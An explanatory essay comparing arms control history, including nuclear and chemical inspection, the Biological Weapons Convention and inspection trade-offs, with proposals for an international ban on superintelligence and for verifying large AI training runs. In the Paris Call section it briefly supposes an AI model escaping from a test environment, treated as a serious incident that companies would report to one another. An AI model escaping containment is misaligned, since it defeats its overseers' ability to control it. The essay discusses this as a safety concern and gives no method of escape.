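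Supporters of this view read nuclear history as a series of partial agreements with one aim, preventing nuclear war. The Baruch Plan tried to solve everything at once and failed, while later treaties dealt separately with testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. Supporters also point out that many treaties include ways to update the rules. If a company found a way around an AI treaty, governments could tell it to stop and then close the gap in the rules. Waiting for exact rules also carries risk, because AI moves faster than diplomacy.

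Most countries with nuclear weapons have not promised not to use them first, although people who make this argument sometimes claim they have. Of the nine, only China and India have such a policy, and India makes an exception for retaliation against chemical or biological attacks. The Soviet Union made the promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have not ruled out first use, nor has North Korea, whose 2022 law allows it to strike first in some circumstances. Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

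The claim that the goal was broadly shared is only loosely true. Hardly anyone wanted a nuclear war, but the two largest powers thought more weapons would help prevent one, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In 1958, both also wanted protection from surprise attack but could not agree on an agenda. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Treaties, deterrence and luck may all have contributed to this, but nobody can say how much each did.

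The argument is stronger when the goal is narrower. Governments accepted inspection of nuclear material before anyone had chosen the 8 kg figure. American and Soviet naval officers agreed to keep their ships "well clear" of each other and never needed a distance in metres. In both cases, the parties had already agreed on something fairly specific that each would do or stop doing. A government that agreed to let inspectors measure its plutonium knew what it was giving up, which it could not have known from a general goal of preventing nuclear war.

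"Do not build superintelligence" falls between the two. It names an act, but a company can't tell from it whether building its next model would count. A government might sincerely support the ban and still believe that its own laboratories were far from breaking it. Negotiators would then have to decide what counts as building superintelligence, which MIRI tried to do with training limits and the bill with a list of traits.

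Later updates can fix a rule only if they come quickly enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists, and its members used it to help add Novichok agents. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Suppose that AI software becomes six times as efficient each year, and that a compute limit stays the same for 27 months:

6^(27/12) ≈ 56

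By the end, developers could build a model that would have required about 56 times as much computation by the old standard, without breaking the limit. The delay did little harm in the chemical case because the general ban already covered the new agents. For AI, governments would need either a similarly broad ban or a procedure as fast as MIRI's.

### The Pandemic Agreement

People who want to start with a goal cite the Pandemic Agreement as a warning of what happens without one. In 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate an agreement on pandemics. Different groups wanted it to provide fair access to vaccines, stronger health systems, reliable supply chains or closer attention to animal diseases. The text that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 contains many general obligations and states that WHO cannot dictate national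 health policy. On this view, the negotiations produced so little because governments had never agreed on what the treaty was for.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Governments shared the aim of preventing another pandemic and limiting the damage if one came, but they disagreed about what each should contribute. Poorer countries were reluctant to hand over samples of dangerous viruses if companies elsewhere would use them to make vaccines that the poorer countries' own people could not get. Countries with large drug industries did not want to force companies to give away products or technology.

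Under the agreement, participating manufacturers are to offer WHO a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. But governments left the terms for sharing samples and products to a later annex, and the agreement can't take effect without it. They had agreed on a shared aim and an exact figure before completing the bargain between those who had the samples and those who had the factories.

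A superintelligence treaty would need a similar bargain, because governments would have to sign it. Supporters of starting with a goal say the two cases differ because people who want a superintelligence treaty agree on what to stop. That is mostly true of campaigners, but a country with leading AI companies would give up more than a country without any, and might ask for something in return. Countries further behind might want assurance that the leaders would not keep their advantage forever.

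### Whether governments share an aim on AI

In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning and intended to keep winning. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Sanders and Casar use the same word for something they want to ban permanently, so two American politicians could use it to mean different things.

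Trump gave the speech in the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Sanders urged the two presidents to agree on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. Trump later said that he and Xi both liked the idea of guardrails, but this does not show that either would accept a limit on his own country's AI.

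The sponsors' bill would make it US policy to seek an international ban, but Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Foreign governments could likewise object to pausing without the United States, since a country that stops alone accepts the disadvantages of stopping and still faces the danger from models built elsewhere.

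Governments probably do share some narrower aims, such as keeping control of their own AI and preventing terrorists from using a model to design a biological weapon. The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a government can fear an uncontrolled superintelligence and still hope to build a controlled one before its rivals do. As long as leaders think they can do this, fear of the technology may make them hurry. They would share the aim of a superintelligence treaty only if they believed that no country could control such a system, or that losing the race would be less dangerous than continuing it.

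Negotiations might still help by showing what each government is willing to trade. William Foster thought the surprise attack talks had done this, but they did not produce a shared aim.

### Pledges without limits

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

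The promise on testing is weak because each signer decides what is appropriate, as in the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so they may not have to change anything.

The promise to share alerts is more useful because it commits signers to a definite action and doesn't depend on a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The operators at Three Mile Island might have acted differently if the warning from Davis-Besse had reached them. If one AI company learns that its model has escaped from a test environment, a prompt alert could help others check theirs. The signers would need to agree on which incidents count as serious, but they could start with obvious cases.

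Signers of the Paris Call could also strengthen the pledge without first agreeing on a limit, by adding regular reports like those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each year they could publish a list of the models they had released, who had tested each one, and which ones they had decided not to test. Outsiders could then see how each company interpreted "where appropriate".

Such a pledge can't give a company or country much confidence that its rivals will slow down. To be confident, a company or country would need to know what its rivals had agreed not to do and be able to check. Google, Meta and the two leading AI powers have not joined the Paris Call, so even full compliance would leave much of the competition unaffected.

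On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Whether a year is long enough depends on what the framework contains. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on accident warnings within months but took eight years to agree on a reactor safety treaty. A duty to report serious AI incidents might therefore be possible by late 2027. Independent oversight will be harder to agree on while the US president rejects international control of AI.

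## Where AI and nuclear weapons differ for the writing of rules

The independent oversight Guterres called for would require governments to let outsiders examine work that they and their companies keep secret. Governments have accepted such inspections at nuclear reactors and chemical plants, but not in biological laboratories or for satellites. Research on why governments accepted them in some fields but not others helps show which limits on AI they might be able to write and check.

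### Why inspection can make a government less safe

Two rivals that limited their weapons equally could be as safe as before and save a great deal of money, yet rivals seldom agree to such limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspection is often the obstacle. Letting inspectors in could ease a rival's fear of cheating, but someone who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, as Kistiakowsky feared in the surprise attack talks.

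Their mathematical model sets two conditions for a deal that needs inspectors. The inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying. They must also not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the first condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect a programme that has not succeeded. *S* is the most that the cheater can lose if the deal ends, *G* is what it gains from the new weapon, and *k* is the cost of the programme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If *G* is 60, inspectors need at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting such a programme. If *G* is 100, they need at least 89 per cent.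 A country that can safely accept inspections with at most a 60 per cent chance of detection could make the first deal but not the second.

Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would need very close monitoring if the first country to build one could dominate the others.

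Their clearest historical case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which was in charge of hiding weapons programmes and also protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support the argument, because his officials discuss the risk that inspections posed to the regime.

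Between the world wars, the main naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, since spies could easily see such large ships during the years they took to build. The same powers could not agree to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would reveal how low the country's military stocks were, and that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise of help against Germany.

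Careful design can reduce how much an inspection exposes. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed much less. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a company's plant in Utah. The banned SS-20 missile looked like the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without anyone opening the missile.

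These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it does. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not the share of spending that easier inspection would have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also treat domestic opposition to treaties as mostly a result of the trade-off. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to a summary of her 2026 book, New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible.

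### Military and civilian uses

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argued in 2023 that two properties of a technology determine how severe the trade-off is. **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors in a drone factory may learn about many other products and weapons.

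They classified 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970; governments agreed on limits | 16 cases, including warships and tanks; many agreements, with no inspection or tightly restricted inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology; some agreements, the strongest with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons; almost no agreements |

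Satellites had moved into the worst category by the time the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit anti-satellite weapons, which they did three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it, and they thought inspections would reveal too much about their other military satellites.

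The pattern is suggestive, but the two researchers scored each technology themselves, using only "high" or "low", and one case can have several causes. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, while the SALT I talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles' move into underground silos, which, unlike earlier launch sites, didn't look like the launch pads of civilian rockets. Both changes happened in the same years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

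Vaynman and Volpe predicted that military AI would have both unfavourable properties and that governments would do better to regulate behaviour. Their data can't provide a direct test of this because they left out two groups that include much of military AI: components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity.

A limit on all large training runs would also avoid part of the problem, because inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a run was military or civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of only military ones. That ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A ban on all large training runs would likewise do the most harm in the countries that expect the most from AI. Inspectors could still see other secret work in the same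 data centre.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention's **general purpose criterion** tests whether the owner of a toxic chemical has a permitted purpose for it, such as farming or medicine. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but an army that drops a barrel of it on a town breaks the convention, although chlorine is on none of the convention's lists.

These revisable lists, called schedules, sort chemicals by risk. Sarin, a nerve agent, is in Schedule 1, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics, so it is in Schedule 3. A plant must declare it only above 30 tonnes a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes this sorting among its lessons for AI.

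A similar criterion would suit some dangers from AI better than others. A treaty could ban any use of AI to design nerve agents, whatever the model. But because the criterion depends on what the owner intends, it would not stop a company that wants only to cure diseases from building a system it can't control. A rule against that danger has to refer to what a system can do, or to a proxy such as training compute.

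The procedures for chemical weapons inspections date from 1997 and still largely work because the weapons have changed little. Leklem and Maheshwari expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need new methods much more often.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar criterion but no schedules or inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Talks on a protocol to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence research and export controls. The technology made each dispute harder to settle. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who checks what it is making may see a company's most valuable process. Microbes also multiply, so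 a government can grow a stockpile from a tiny sample, and no amount would serve as a benchmark the way 8 kg of plutonium does.

AI shares features with both nuclear and biological technology. Training a leading model takes a large industrial plant, as enriching uranium does, but anyone who has the finished model can copy it.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, tests these ideas on an imaginary agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and undeclared ones would be illegal. AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if they didn't match.

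The agreement would give warning but would not limit what either country could build. Daley assumes both countries want this warning, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead might become permanent, the leader would have little reason to sign.

Timing also matters, because a warning has to arrive before the developer has trained and copied the model. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in

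10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Monthly reports could therefore come too late. More frequent and detailed records would give earlier warning but also reveal more. A rival might use chip lists, network traffic and patterns of use to work out how fast a country could expand its computing, where its bottlenecks were and which sites served its armed forces.

Daley's main claim is that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Analysts with AI tools could catch more cheating, but they could also extract more secrets from the same records, including records that a rival had stored for years. A government that feared this would hand over less. Its rival would then be less certain that it was complying, and opponents of the agreement at home would demand still more access. The evidence for these steps is uneven:

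| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict access that would expose secrets | Shown in past cases, including Iraq and the INF talks |
| Opponents use the remaining doubt to demand more | Shown in the test-ban debates that Gallagher studied |
| AI tools will extract important secrets from harmless-looking records | Argued; nobody has tested it under a real agreement |
| The steps reinforce each other until agreement becomes harder | Argued |

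Daley mentions one set of experiments, in which researchers measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. The results suggest that a remedy may be possible, but the researchers didn't test the feedback that Daley describes.

Daley's warning applies mainly to tools that need a rival's own records and let the user answer many questions from them. Other tools have helped arms control. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible because each country could count missiles without entering the other's territory. The neutron detector helped the INF Treaty because inspectors could use it to answer one question while learning little else.

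He would therefore design the system to reveal only whether a country has complied, and let that country check what the monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a state's intelligence services. He also wants independent experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiators commit to positions. This is much as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the test ban, but he wants it done in far less than two decades.

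### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many propose an international agency like the IAEA, and their critics raise several recurring objections.

Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be copied. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If someone steals plutonium, the accounts may show a loss, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Afina and Lewis concluded in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (June 2023) that methods like the IAEA's would fail for this kind of reason.

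The usual reply is that chips and data centres are physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares advanced chips to nuclear material because both are expensive, countable and available from only a few suppliers. Baker argued in 2023 that, with preparation, governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification has been. The 100,000 chips in the example above would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is hard to hide from anyone who can monitor the power grid.

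AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, answers that smugglers have already moved many advanced chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Smuggling is a serious problem for export controls, which try to keep chips out of a country. It matters less to a monitor looking for one very large cluster, though a developer might split a training run across several smaller sites. The reply about hardware is therefore fairly strong for rules on training new models, but weak for rules on who may possess a model that already exists.

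Critics also point out that governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI. Inspectors have long visited privately owned chemical plants and reactors, but companies have their own reasons to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that commercial competition and military competition between governments would each drive AI forward even if the other ended. Companies can also hire inspectors away. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

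Another objection is that AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Researchers have tested much more capable models since then, but governments still have no disaster that they all interpret in the same way. Even such a disaster might not be enough to bring about an agreement. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after Hiroshima and failed, and the NPT took another 22 years. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw that they would gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

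The AI Frontiers commentary also argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. "No bomb" is therefore an obvious place to draw a line, while any threshold for AI is partly arbitrary. The commentary allows that superintelligence might be an exception, but a drafter would still need a lower limit to stop developers before they reached it.

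Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it can show what to avoid or make an ambitious idea seem worth discussing. Her sample can't show how often such comparisons are useful, since she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI.

### The Uppsala comparisons

In April 2026, about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days online analysing a database of 128 arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They worked in more than 20 teams, and several teams asked how governments have checked compliance and what this implies for AI.

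*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly 40 per cent of the arms control agreements it studied have no formal oversight. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These totals depend on the paper's definitions. It includes the SALT agreements, for example, which relied on each country's own satellites for verification. An agreement without formal oversight may also be easy to check, as the battleship limits were.

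For autonomous weapons, the team recommends the method that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, in which states committed to a shared goal before negotiating, set a deadline and allowed votes. This supports the view that a goal can come first, but mainly among governments that already want the same thing.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, covers 99 verification provisions in 31 agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 provisions. In agreements with more members, an international body carried out the inspections under 47 per cent of provisions. A worldwide AI treaty would probably need such a body too, since nearly 200 governments can't all inspect one another. These figures are less reliable than they look, because a long treaty contributes many provisions. Leklem and Maheshwari use the same 99 provisions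 but attribute them to 33 agreements.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Miars, Riley and colleagues, scores the strength of treaty verification from 0 to 100, using six features such as the number of checks and how much inspectors may see. START I scored 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on the more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The team chose the weights, and different weights would change the ranking. The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not whether inspectors would catch cheating.

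Strict inspection doesn't seem to stop governments from ratifying what they have signed. Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no statistically significant link between the number of verification provisions and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. They suspect that domestic politics matters more, though they can't show this with their data. They also warn that AI differs because a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with looser rules.

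Their result doesn't contradict Coe and Vaynman, since the database contains only agreements that governments concluded. It leaves out negotiations that failed because of fear of inspection, such as those over limits on air forces between the world wars.
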